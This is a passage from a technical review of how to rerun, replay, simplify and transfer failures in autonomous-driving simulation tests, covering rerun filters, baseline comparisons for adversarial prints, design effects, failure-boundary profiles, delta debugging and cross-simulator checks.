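| Also fail in three reruns | 0.0002 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The search finds about 29 failures, of which about 30% recur in one rerun. The rate is this low because two thirds of the reported failures happened by chance in scenarios that nearly always pass. Nothing changed between the search and the reruns, though a tester who saw this rate might suspect otherwise.

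Almost all the scenarios that fail three reruns in a row have a 90% failure rate. But keeping only these scenarios discards, on average, 2.4 of the nine 90% scenarios that the search found, because each has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three reruns.

The filter works this well only because no scenario in the example has a failure rate between 2% and 90%. If the search had also included 50 scenarios with a failure rate of 50%, about 25 of them would have failed in the search and about three of those would have passed the filter. Nearly a third of the surviving scenarios would then fail only half the time. Three reruns are good at removing flukes but give a poor estimate of p, as the lower limit of 0.29 suggests.

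*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes a filter that counted a failure only if every rerun also failed. The paper advises choosing the number of reruns through preliminary experiments. A scenario with a 90% failure rate survives this filter 73% of the time with three reruns but only 35% of the time with ten. When every rerun must fail, adding reruns makes the surviving failures more reliable but discards more real ones. With ten reruns, a threshold of seven failures would keep 99% of scenarios with a 90% failure rate and 17% of those with a 50% failure rate.

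The estimated failure rate has to exclude the run that discovered the failure, since the scenario would not have been rerun if that run had passed. If a scenario fails in 2% of runs and a tester reruns it nine times, the nine reruns alone give an estimate of 2% on average. Including the discovering run raises that average to (1 + 9 × 0.02)/10, or 11.8%, almost six times the true rate.

Rerunning until the failure returns is worse, because every scenario that can fail will eventually do so. A scenario that fails in 2% of runs takes 50 reruns on average to fail again, but the number varies widely, and testers who see a failure early will report a high rate. If each tester stops at the first new failure and divides one by the number of reruns, the average estimate is about 8%. A tester can avoid this bias by fixing the number of reruns beforehand and reporting all of them.

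Testers can stop early if their calculation accounts for the stopping rule. For example, a tester who decides in advance to stop at the third failure, and sees it in run N, can estimate p without bias as 2/(N − 1). *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method for comparing two robot controllers that accounts for repeated checks of the results, so testers can stop early when the difference is clear. The method also accepts scores with more than two values, which can reduce the number of runs further. In a driving test, the closest distance to the pedestrian distinguishes narrow misses from wide ones, which a pass/fail score would count equally as passes.

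*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) uses separate runs for selection and measurement. The researchers searched for pairs of nearly identical driving situations in which a model succeeded in one and failed in the other. They kept a pair if this happened in at least two of three runs, then ran each remaining pair ten more times. A pair that shows this pattern only 20% of the time has a 10% chance of passing the first filter, and the ten new runs should reveal its low rate. The final criterion is lenient, however, because the researchers treat any replication percentage above zero as evidence for the pair. Even a pair that shows the pattern 5% of the time has a 40% chance of meeting that criterion.

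### Comparison with an unattacked baseline

Ten collisions in ten runs with an adversarial print show that the car usually crashes in this scene, but they are not evidence of the print's effect unless the car drives the same scene safely without it. The comparison needs repeated runs both with and without the print.

*Dynamic Deception* reports five stops in ten runs with the adversarial print and one in ten with ordinary clothes. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 14% for this difference. The test holds the total at six stops. There are 38,760 ways to choose six runs out of 20, and in 2,730 of them (7%) at least five are runs with the print. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 14%. Six stops against one would have given 6%, and seven against one 2%.

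An experiment with ten runs of each kind is likely to miss even a large effect. If a print raised the failure rate from 10% to 50%, the experiment would give a p-value below the usual 5% threshold only about 30% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 25 runs of each kind. A p-value above the threshold after ten runs of each kind is therefore weak evidence that a print does nothing.

A Bayesian comparison gives the probability that one success rate is higher than another. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one robot controller succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. If all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the second controller is actually better is 11%. Fisher's test on the same counts gives 26%, which is the probability of a difference at least this extreme if the two were equally good. For the pedestrians,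 the Bayesian method gives a 97% probability that the print raises the stopping rate. This sounds much stronger than Fisher's 14%, although the data are the same. The results differ partly because the Bayesian figure concerns only one direction and partly because the method assigns zero probability to the print having exactly no effect. A report should state which method it used and give the raw counts.

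Pairing helps when the scenes differ a lot from one another. The tester runs each scene once with the print and once without, and counts only the scenes where the two results differ. Suppose that among 50 scenes, 15 fail only with the print and three fail only without it. If the print had no effect, each of these 18 scenes would be equally likely to fail with it or without it, and a split at least this uneven would happen 0.8% of the time. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses pairs in this way, and only on scenarios that played no part in choosing which robot controllers to confirm. The researchers also tighten the limits to allow for testing several controllers at once, and adversarial testers should do the same if they try several prints.

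In CARLA, paired runs can differ by more than the effect of the change being tested. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a plan to count crashes in 100 CARLA runs, repeat the runs with the same seeds after inserting faults into the software, and attribute any extra crashes to the faults. A baseline is sensible because the simple driving program often crashed without inserted faults, but subtracting the baseline count works only if the seeds reproduce the runs. If they don't, and each run has a 30% chance of a crash, two campaigns with identical software will typically differ by six or seven crashes. Running the baseline twice would show how much the crash count changes when the software stays the same.

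A baseline that is compared with many conditions should have more runs than any one of them. A common rule is to give it √k times as many runs as each of the k conditions. Nascimento and colleagues had 200 conditions with about 48 runs each, so this rule gives about 680 baseline runs, far fewer than the 8,695 they used. The roughly 8,000 extra runs reduce the uncertainty of a comparison with a single condition by only about 3%, because most of that uncertainty comes from the condition's 48 runs. The extra runs were more useful for comparisons with pooled groups of 450 runs or more, where they reduce the uncertainty by about 20%.

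### A hundred runs of ten scenarios

Suppose a tester runs ten scenarios ten times each and counts 50 failures. Runs of one scenario resemble one another, so the tester can't treat these as 100 independent observations and report a failure rate of 50%, plus or minus ten percentage points. In the CARLA tests of Osikowicz and colleagues, more than half the scenarios behaved the same way every time while the rest varied, so it is implausible that all scenarios share a single failure rate.

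Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and r, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how similar the runs of one scenario are. If r is 0, the scenario makes no difference to the result, and 100 runs count as 100 independent runs. If r is 1, all runs of a scenario give the same result, the design effect is 10, and the 100 runs count as 10.

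Let σ² be the variance of the failure rate between scenarios, and let w be the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much results vary between runs of the same scenario. Then r = σ²/(σ² + w), and the variance of the average failure rate over N scenarios with m runs each is (σ² + w/m)/N.

In the example, suppose five of the scenarios fail 90% of the time and five fail 10% of the time. Then σ² = 0.16, w = 0.09 and r = 0.64. The design effect is 6.8, so the 100 runs are worth about 15 independent ones. The margin of error depends on the claim:

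| Claim | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Failure rate in these ten scenarios | ± 6 points |
| Treating all 100 runs as independent | ± 10 points |
| Failure rate in other scenarios of this kind | ± 25 points |

The usual calculation overstates the uncertainty in claims about the ten scenarios that the tester ran and greatly understates it in claims about new scenarios.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same effect outside driving. They gave 99 programming problems to 16 language models and ran each problem and prompt five times. The median r was 0.74, and pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. Models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. A driving study needs its own estimate of r rather than this one, which requires at least two runs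 per scenario. For random Pylot tests, r may be much lower. It would be about 0.3 if the 66 tests that failed at least once in ten runs all had the same failure rate and accounted for all 19 failures in the single-run search.

### Failure-boundary profiles

A failure rate describes one exact arrangement of a scene. The car might hit a pedestrian every time she steps out 15 metres ahead and never when she steps out 30 metres ahead. At some distance in between, it would hit her half the time. A tester can estimate where the result changes by varying the distance in steps instead of repeating one arrangement.

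*Beyond Infraction Scores* turns this idea into a method called *failure-boundary profiles*. The researchers tested seven driving systems in CARLA on seven families of scenes. Within each family, only one measured factor changes, such as the width of a gap or the time between oncoming cars. In the Charger gauntlet family, two parked cars leave a gap that narrows in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers classify gaps below 2.30 metres as blocked to allow for mirrors and a safety margin. Each system drives each gap with three traffic seeds, making 36 runs per system.

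From these runs the researchers estimate two curves. *Commitment* is the probability that the car tries to pass, and *competence* is the probability that it passes without contact. They fit each with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

Here x is the width of the gap, β is the steepness of the curve, and x* is the boundary, where the probability is one half. If some width separates all the failures from all the passes, no single curve fits best, and the researchers report the two neighbouring widths between which the result flipped.

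A fitted boundary comes with a bootstrap interval. The computer repeatedly draws three runs at random from the three at each width, allowing repeats, and refits the curve each time. The spread of the resulting boundaries gives the interval.

| Driving system | Starts trying to pass | Starts passing without contact |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (rule-based) | 3.14 m (3.02–3.26) | 3.14 m (3.02–3.26) |
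| TFv6 | 2.82 m (2.59–3.06) | 2.84 m (2.59–3.14) |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m (1.95–2.35) | 2.51 m |
| BridgeDrive | At every width | 2.90 m |
| SimLingo | At every width | 3.38 m |

TFv6, which drives from a camera, lidar and radar, tries to pass only through gaps it can usually get through. BridgeDrive and SimLingo drive into the parked cars even when there is no gap. CARLA's driving score doesn't show this difference. SimLingo averaged 52.2 on the blocked gaps, while the systems that always stopped there averaged between 37.8 and 40.6, because pushing through completes more of the route.

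Because a fixed seed does not reproduce a CARLA run, as the researchers' five runs of one scenario showed, they treat every run as a separate draw, even when the seeds match, and pool the three seeds at each step. The seed may matter even less for pedestrians, whose movement in CARLA is completely random even for the same seed according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*. (The pedestrians in the study by Chance and colleagues repeated almost perfectly, but they followed fixed routes.)

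When results are pooled from one run per seed, nobody can tell whether a mixed result came from different traffic or from variation that would occur with the same traffic. Running each seed twice would help separate the two.

Three runs per step are also few for a bootstrap. If a car commits to a given gap 80% of the time, all three runs will show a commitment about half the time. Resampling identical results doesn't change them, so a step with three identical results adds no uncertainty to the interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) documents the same weakness for single proportions. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were often too narrow when the true rate was 0.8 or higher and there were fewer than 50 observations. Adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling corrected this.

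The clearest case in the driving study is one version of a system called PlanT 2.0, which did not stop in any of the 41 runs where it should have. The 95% interval for its overall decision score has zero width, from 0.50 to 0.50. But even if the 41 runs were independent, the exact upper limit on its stopping rate would be 9%.

The logistic curve also assumes that the task gets steadily easier or harder along the scale. That assumption was reasonable for the parked cars but not for left turns across oncoming traffic, where several systems collided at easy gaps as well as hard ones. BridgeDrive's boundary for those turns was 6.61 seconds, with an interval from 4.18 to 8.19 seconds that covers much of the tested range. In such a family, the raw counts at each step are more informative than the boundary.

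Another family keeps the geometry fixed and changes only the object at the roadside. TFv6 refused to pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each, but passed the 12 other objects every time. The researchers call for more runs before concluding that the object matters. Taken together, the 42 runs are already stronger evidence than the three runs for any one object. If four refusals were spread at random among them, all four would fall on just two of the 14 objects only 1.2% of the time. But that calculation tests a pattern found in the same data, so the proper test would be new runs with the vending machine and the chair.

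A tester could measure the boundary with and without an adversarial print. If the car normally stops for a pedestrian who steps out at least 18 metres ahead, but needs at least 24 metres with the print, the print has moved the boundary by six metres. This is easier to interpret than a change in failure rate at one distance, because the same print could raise that rate from 0% to 100% or not at all, depending on the distance tested. *Beyond Infraction Scores* does not test attacks, so the usefulness of profiles for this purpose is still an extrapolation.

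*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) also focuses on conditions near the point where results change. The researchers placed other vehicles at distances close to calculated critical values and ran each test five times, because CARLA could produce different sensor data for the same state. They recorded how often each verdict occurred, which gives more information than the majority verdict alone.

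### Many runs of few scenarios, or few runs of many

Running seven systems on seven families took about 220 hours on one GPU, or roughly six to eight minutes per run. At that speed, 300 runs take 30 to 40 hours. The table compares four ways to allocate these runs, assuming that half the scenarios fail 90% of the time and half fail 10%. The last column gives the exact limits for one scenario in which about half the runs failed, or one run failed if there were three runs or fewer.

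| Design | Margin of error for new scenarios | 95% limits on p for one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 30 runs each | ± 25 points | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 30 scenarios, 10 runs each | ± 15 points | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 100 scenarios, 3 runs each | ± 9 points | 0.01 to 0.91 |
| 300 scenarios, 1 run each | ± 6 points | 0.03 to 1 |

If new scenarios take no more resources to run than repeats, they always reduce the variance of an average over many scenarios more than repeats do. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves this for variants of programming tasks. For a fixed total number of runs, w contributes the same amount to the variance however the tester distributes the runs, while the contribution of σ² shrinks only if the tester uses more scenarios. In the example above, even unlimited repetition of the same scenarios could narrow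 the interval for new scenarios by only 20% compared with running each scenario once.

New scenarios are rarely free, because someone has to build them and check that they work. In the driving study, a vending machine tipped over before any car arrived, and in another scene oncoming cars crashed into each other. If a new scenario costs C and a run costs c, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per scenario as

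m* = √((w/σ²) × (C/c))

With the values above, a scenario should be run three times if creating it takes as many resources as 16 runs, and seven or eight times if creating it takes as many as 100 runs. If a program generates valid scenarios automatically, one run per scenario is best.

Single runs cannot separate w from σ², because the total variance is the same whether every scenario fails half the time or half the scenarios always fail and the rest never do. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend running each item two or three times in a pilot, then using the rest of the budget for new items.

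The choice also depends on who will use the result. A developer fixing a particular collision needs to know how often that scenario fails in order to judge whether a repair worked. If the collision happened in 30% of runs, a repair that changed nothing would still be followed by five runs without a collision 17% of the time. A researcher who claims that a print deceives driving systems in general needs to test it across many junctions, pedestrians and lighting conditions. Ten identical runs at one junction, as in *Dynamic Deception*, cannot show how much the effect varies between places.

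Most adversarial studies make general claims, so they would usually gain more from adding scenes than from adding repeats. Three runs in each of many scenes, with and without the attack, are a reasonable starting point. The tester can then choose the few failures that matter most and run each another 20 or 30 times, leaving the earlier runs out of the estimate.

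## Replaying and simplifying a failure so that it recurs

A collision that happens in one run out of five is slow to debug. A developer needs five runs on average to see it again, and 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Recording a failed run and replaying part of it avoids these repeated runs. Developers can also make the software's modules run in a fixed order, or cut the scenario down to the part that triggers the failure.

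### Replaying the planner's inputs

*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Apollo has to drive around a stationary car near a traffic light. In 16 of 20 simulations, Apollo then stopped well behind a second car waiting for the light to turn green. In the other four, it pulled up beside that car, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit it. Elsewhere the paper reports that the collision appeared only once after 18 reruns, so even its failure rate is uncertain.

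Apollo's planning module does not cause this variation, because it always produces the same path from the same inputs. The developers of Apollo and Autoware both confirmed this for their planners. In a live run, however, message timing affects which inputs the planner has when it starts. It works from a *frame*, which contains the latest messages it has received about the route, the car's position, the traffic lights and the predicted paths of other road users. DeFT reconstructs these frames from a recording of the messages:

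1. **Filter.** For each planned path in the recording, DeFT keeps the types of message that the planner reads and discards any that appeared after the path.
2. **Search.** A new prediction message triggers the planner, so the planner must have taken its frame between that message and the finished path. DeFT picks a random moment in this interval and selects messages from before it, favouring the newest. It never selects a message older than the one of the same type in the previous frame.
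3. **Compare.** DeFT feeds the frames to the planner in their original order, because the planner keeps some information from one frame to the next. It then measures how far each new path is from the recorded one.

The distance between two paths is

D = √( Σ [(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² + (yᵢ − y′ᵢ)²] )

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a point on the recorded path and (x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) is where the new path would put the car at the same moment. The formula sums over all the points, so a constant gap of 10 cm over 100 points gives a distance of 1 metre.

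DeFT only listens to the messages during the run and searches afterward. Recording the inputs inside the planner would be simpler, but the researchers found that this added about 50 milliseconds to a 220-millisecond planning cycle, enough to disturb the timing they wanted to capture.

The researchers used eight test generators to create 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, of which 658 ended in a collision on the first run. They then ran every scenario nine more times. Each round of reruns reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and 471 collisions recurred in all nine rounds. The other 187 were unstable. They make up 3% of all scenarios but 28% of those with a collision, and the second figure is more useful to someone who has just found a collision.

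The failure rates varied widely between scenarios. On average, the 658 collisions recurred in 88% of reruns. If every collision had recurred at that rate, only about 32% would have recurred nine times in a row, but 72% did. Most of the collisions were therefore almost certain to recur, while the 187 unstable ones recurred in roughly 50% to 68% of reruns.

In all 658 cases, every DeFT replay reproduced a path leading to the collision. Of the 231,463 paths that Apollo had planned in the original runs, DeFT reproduced 97% exactly, compared with an average of 0.5% when the researchers reran the scenarios. In tests on Autoware, the median distance between original and replayed paths was zero.

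DeFT cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%, depending on the test generator. For one generator, the average fell from 334 to 75 seconds. These times exclude frame reconstruction. Including the average reconstruction time reduces the savings to between 19% and 71% for the seven generators with published figures. Developers reconstruct the frames only once per failure, so the added time matters less if they replay the failure many times.

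### What the replay leaves out

DeFT's 658 successes are not comparable with the 564 to 598 collisions in each round of reruns, because a rerun tests whether the car crashes again, while a replay tests whether the planner calculates the same path from the same inputs. A deterministic planner must do so if DeFT has found the right frame. A collision that happens once in a thousand runs replays just as reliably as one that happens every time, so replays cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

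The frames also contain only the outputs of perception and prediction. If the detector missed the pedestrian in the dark coat, every replay repeats the effects of that miss but doesn't test whether the detector would miss her again.

DeFT would even attribute this collision to the planner, because it calls a path faulty if following it leads to the recorded violation. But the planner would have responded correctly to a wrong input. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes how small failures early in the chain of modules show up later, which makes the original fault hard to find.

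To test perception, a developer could record the camera images and feed them to the detector again. This would show only whether the detector fails on those exact images, since the camera would record slightly different ones in a new run. Huai and colleagues warn that recording raw sensor data can slow down the ADS, although this matters less in synchronous mode, where the simulator waits for the ADS.

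Replay is also weak evidence that a repair has worked, because the planner's new path might hit the same car a metre further on. Huai and colleagues treat a changed path as a sign that the planner now avoids the violation, but only a new closed-loop run can rule out such a collision.

### Fixing the order of the modules

Making the whole ADS deterministic keeps perception in the test. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo et al., 2026) gives the example of a planner that normally bases a command on the third camera image but uses the second if the detector runs slightly late. A fault caused by the older image may disappear in the next run.

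Under their scheme, each component reads its inputs and publishes its outputs at preset moments, however quickly it finishes its calculations. A component with no output sends an empty message, so the sequence of events never depends on the results. The researchers prove that the same inputs then always produce the same behaviour, provided every component is deterministic.

Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026), in *RSLCPP*, take the simpler approach of running all the ROS 2 modules in a single process and advancing simulated time only when no task is waiting. They ran a benchmark 100 times on each of six processors, and all 600 runs ended in the same state. A program that estimates a vehicle's position from lidar data also gave identical results on every processor they tested, although its results had varied on some of those processors under ordinary ROS 2.

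A deterministic simulation shows only one of the many possible orders of events. If its settings always give the planner the third image, a collision that happens only when the planner gets the second will never occur in the simulator, though it still could on a road. RSLCPP lets users delay messages by a chosen amount, so a tester could try several delays, find one that produces the failure, and reuse it to make the failure recur with perception running. The tester would still have to control the simulator and any random sampling in the neural networks separately.

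### Delta debugging on a small example

A failing scenario often contains many parts that have nothing to do with the failure. *Delta debugging* is an algorithm that removes them automatically. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (2000), Cleve and Zeller used it on a crash in the Mozilla web browser, where it reduced 95 user actions to three in 39 test runs.

The algorithm splits the scenario into parts and tests each part alone. If one fails, it continues with that part. Otherwise it tests the scenario with each part removed in turn and continues with the first version that still fails. If none fails, it splits the scenario into smaller parts and starts again.

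Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in a scene with four removable elements: a parked van, rain, the pedestrian and an oncoming car. The collision happens whenever both the van and the pedestrian are present, because the van hides her until the last moment.

| Run | Elements in the scene | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Van, rain | Pass |
| 2 | Pedestrian, oncoming car | Pass |
| 3–6 | Each element alone | Pass |
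| 7 | Rain, pedestrian, oncoming car | Pass |
| 8 | Van, pedestrian, oncoming car | Collision, so drop the rain |
| 9 | Van, oncoming car | Pass |
| 10 | Van, pedestrian | Collision, so drop the oncoming car |

The algorithm stops here because the tests with only the van and only the pedestrian have already passed. The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. In larger scenarios, removing several elements at once might still give a smaller failing test. For n elements, the algorithm needs about log₂ n runs in the best case and n² + 3n in the worst.

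All of this assumes that one run is enough to tell whether a scene fails. If the car hits the pedestrian in only 60% of runs with both the van and the pedestrian, the algorithm finds the correct pair only about half the time. In 34% of attempts it keeps one unnecessary element, and in 16% it removes nothing, because each version that should have failed happened to pass.

Chance failures cause the opposite mistake. If the van and the pedestrian together always lead to a collision, but every other combination has a 5% chance of some collision, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the eight runs that pass in the table will fail. The algorithm then continues with a scene that lacks the van or the pedestrian, and the developer ends up studying a different problem.

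### Thirty runs per decision

Valle and colleagues adapt delta debugging to systems whose results vary. Their version is simpler in that it shortens a test without removing arbitrary elements. In their running example, a small rover follows a circuit through 20 waypoints and leaves it at waypoint 17. The algorithm discards everything after that point, then tries starting the rover at waypoints 9, 13 and 15. The rover still fails when started from 13 but not from 15, so the algorithm settles on 14.

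Each of these decisions uses 30 runs by default. The algorithm first runs the original test repeatedly, groups similar failures and selects the largest group as its target. It accepts a shorter test if that test meets two conditions:

- **Frequency.** The odds of the target failure in the original test, divided by the odds in the shorter one, must be at most 1.68.
- **Characteristics.** A Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of measurements by rank, must find no significant difference between the old and new failures, for example in where the rover left the circuit.

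If the original test failed in 18 of 30 runs, its odds of failure are 18/12, or 1.5, and a shorter test needs at least 15 failures in 30 runs. A shorter test with an unchanged failure rate of 60% would have fewer than 15 failures about 10% of the time, and one with a rate of 40% would have at least 15 about 18% of the time. Thirty runs therefore reduce the chance of a mistake but don't eliminate it. The check on characteristics is weakest when the shorter test rarely fails, because a Mann–Whitney test seldom detects a difference with so few observations.

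To save time, a second version of the algorithm runs each shorter test once and continues provisionally if the test fails in the expected way. It runs a test 30 times only when the test passes or the search is nearly finished, and goes back to an earlier version of the test if this check fails. This was significantly faster in six of 14 tests. A third version also looks for natural restarting points, such as moments when all the lifts in a building are standing still.

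The experiments used three systems, none of them a road car. The first was an industrial program that assigns lifts to passengers using a partly random search. The second was the rover, which steers by camera and neural network in the Gazebo simulator. The third was a simulated robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a model that turns images and written instructions into movements. The table gives results for the third version of the algorithm with 30 runs per check, averaged over five reductions of each test.

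| System | Reduction in time to failure | Runs in which the reduced test failed | Time per reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts, six tests | 83–96% | 95–100% | 1.7–3.6 hours |
| Rover, three circuits | 60–84% | 93–100% | 3.3–6.8 hours |
| Robot arm, three tasks | 93% | 75–99% | 5–10 minutes |

The arm's result is the same for every task because the algorithm reached the shortest test it was allowed to produce. The rover is the closest to an automated car, and its results show the risk of using too few runs. On one circuit, using ten runs per check produced reduced tests that failed only 56% of the time, compared with 100% when using 30. Using 40 runs took 12 hours instead of about three and did not improve the result.

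The method could be slow in CARLA. At the six to eight minutes per run mentioned earlier, checking one shortened scenario 30 times would take three to four hours on one GPU.

### Why shorter tests fail more reliably

The reduced tests generally failed in a larger share of runs than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that runs have more chances to diverge the longer the simulation lasts, so cutting the seconds irrelevant to the failure reduces unrelated variation.

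That explanation is plausible, but two other effects would also make reduced tests fail more often. The frequency condition rejects shorter tests that fail much less often than the original but never rejects one for failing more often, so the search favours reliable failures. More importantly, the reduced test starts closer to the failure. Suppose a car gets into a dangerous position in 30% of runs, and a collision follows in 95% of those. The full scenario then fails in 28.5% of runs, while a reduced scenario that starts in the dangerous position fails in 95%, although nothing about the car has changed.

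The reduced scene's higher failure rate is useful for debugging but would greatly exaggerate the danger of the original scenario. Testers should keep the two scenes' rates separate and run the attack-free comparison scene from the same shortened start.

Starting the test later can also change the cause of the failure. An ADS stores data on objects it has recently tracked. Suppose it detected the pedestrian, lost track of her for half a second and then hit her. If the test begins after the loss, the ADS has no record of her. The collision may still occur, but because the detector never found her. Restoring the car's position and speed is therefore not enough for this kind of failure, and the tester may need to keep a few seconds of driving before the failure.

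### Same outcome or same cause

Valle and colleagues recognise a failure by its measurable characteristics, while DeFT checks for the same planned path. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard by checking whether a new scenario preserves the cause of the failure. The method starts with a failure that DriveFuzz, a test generator, found while Autoware was driving in CARLA. A language model describes the likely cause, including which road users matter and how they interact, and proposes variations in traffic, route or weather. Fixed rules then turn each proposal into a scenario file.

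In one case, another road user blocked the car's route and the car collided with it. A language model given only the original scene and the label "collision" produced a variation in which the car ran a red light instead. When the model was also given a description of the cause, its variation kept the original conflict.

The researchers sort the results into four categories: invalid scenarios, scenarios without a failure, different failures, and failures with the same root cause. Reviewers then judge from videos and logs whether the cause was strictly preserved, partly preserved (or close to the point where the failure disappears), or not preserved. The counts below come from 30 original failures and six language models, with one variation for each pairing of failure and model.

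| Judgement | With a description of the cause | With only the scene and the label |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly preserved | 65 | 53 |
| Partly preserved or borderline | 34 | 27 |
| Not preserved | 81 | 100 |
| Total | 180 | 180 |

The difference in strict preservation is not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Including the partial cases makes it significant (p = 0.011), but this calculation probably understates the uncertainty because it treats the 180 pairs as independent when they come from only 30 failures.

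With a description of the cause, 94 of the 180 variations produced some violation, but the reviewers confirmed the original cause in only 65. Counting every violation as a reproduction would have overstated the number of reproductions by almost half. The strict rate fell as the original failure included more types of violation, from 62.5% with one type to 25% with two and 5.6% with three.

The researchers also checked 169 failures from DriveFuzz and found that the recorded violations were wrong in 13 cases and uncertain in another 19.

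Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements involve interpretation and that the simulator was unstable. The experiment also lacks a control in which the 30 original scenarios run again unchanged. If an original scenario failed in only half of its runs, many of its variations would pass by chance, and the reviewers would wrongly conclude that those variations had removed the cause of the failure.

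An experiment can establish a cause more firmly than a reviewer can. Cleve and Zeller define a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred, so a tester can check a suspected cause by removing it. If perception misses a pedestrian, the tester can rerun the scene while giving the prediction and planning modules her true position. If the car hits her in six of ten ordinary runs and in none of ten runs with the corrected position, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 1%, which is fairly strong evidence that the perception error caused the collisions.

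In an adversarial perception test, two failures can reasonably be counted as the same if the car hits the same road user, the detector makes the same kind of error shortly beforehand, and correcting that error prevents the collision. A tester can check the first two conditions in every run and the third in a separate set of runs.

### What each kind of repetition proves

| Method | What a repeated failure proves | What remains unknown |
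|---|---|---|
| Replaying the planner's inputs | The planner produces the same path from these inputs | Whether perception would err again, and how often the car would crash |
| Replaying camera images | The detector makes the same error on these images | Whether new images would cause the error, and whether it would matter |
| Rerunning the full scenario | The whole system can fail again; many runs show how often | Which module is responsible |
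| Rerunning a reduced scenario | The remaining elements are enough to cause the failure | How often the full scenario reaches this point |

A claim that an adversarial print endangers pedestrians needs full reruns, because only they include the approach, the detector and the car's response. Replays and reduced scenarios are better for finding and repairing the fault. A reduced scenario also makes a repair quicker to check. If it failed 95% of the time before the repair, one pass afterward gives about as much assurance as 14 passes in a row of a full scenario that failed 20% of the time. That assurance covers only the part of the drive that the reduced scenario contains.

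## Repeating a failure in another simulator or on a real vehicle

A scenario that fails in 30 runs out of 30 may fail because of an error in the simulator. Reruns can't expose an error that every run contains, such as a pedestrian's badly rendered coat. The simulator's lidar model might also return too few points from a person, or its physics might give the car brakes that are too weak. From 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 7.7 metres, while one that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 10.3 metres and hits a pedestrian nine metres ahead, even if the detector finds her immediately.

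*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, defines the *reality gap* as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. Testers can look for its effects by repeating a failure on a real vehicle or, more cheaply, in a second simulator.

### A pedestrian detector in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues moved tests of PeVi, a pedestrian warning system, between two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. PeVi warns the driver but doesn't brake. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed. Forty searches in each simulator produced 400 scenarios, all of which ended in a collision or a near miss. The researchers counted a scenario as unsafe if PeVi had also failed to detect the pedestrian.

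The researchers kept the scene plain, with a straight road, no buildings and no shadows, but some differences between the simulators remained. PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms, and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman in different clothes who pumped her arms like a sprinter. The researchers then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one.

| Result in the second simulator | 229 unsafe scenarios from PreScan, run in Pro-SiVIC | 236 unsafe scenarios from Pro-SiVIC, run in PreScan |
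|---|---|---|
| Collision or near miss, pedestrian not detected | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Collision or near miss, pedestrian detected | 45 (20%) | 0 |
| No collision or near miss | 106 (46%) | 24 (10%) |

Most of the PreScan failures that disappeared did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. The detector, PeVi, can't have caused this, because it doesn't influence the car's path. Either the simulators moved the car and the pedestrian differently, or the conversion of positions and angles between simulators was inexact. A tester who compared only pass/fail results might have blamed the detector.

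The detection result also changed in 83 of the 275 PreScan scenarios that stayed dangerous in Pro-SiVIC. These 275 include scenarios where PeVi had originally detected the pedestrian. In the other direction, the result changed in none of 276. Both comparisons use the same two simulators and the same detector, so the difference must come largely from the scenarios, which each search had selected for being dangerous in its own simulator. A transfer rate therefore applies to a particular set of scenarios moved in a particular direction, not to the pair of simulators in general.

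Flakiness probably does not explain these results. PeVi missed about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages because it could not read them fast enough, so Borg and colleagues ran every Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent value of each score. This is a sensible way to compare simulators, but it hides how much the 20 runs varied.

When the Pro-SiVIC scenarios ran in PreScan, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning zone changed by at most a metre in 87% of cases, but the time to collision, which came from the simulated sensor, changed by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half. Borg and colleagues recommend scores that depend as little as possible on a simulator's sensor model. A perception test can't avoid the sensor model, but testers can use distance to decide whether a run failed and record detection separately.

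In both simulators, PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario where the car drove at 72 km/h or faster. A finding about a range of conditions can therefore hold in another simulator even when many individual failures do not recur there.

### Failures in three simulators

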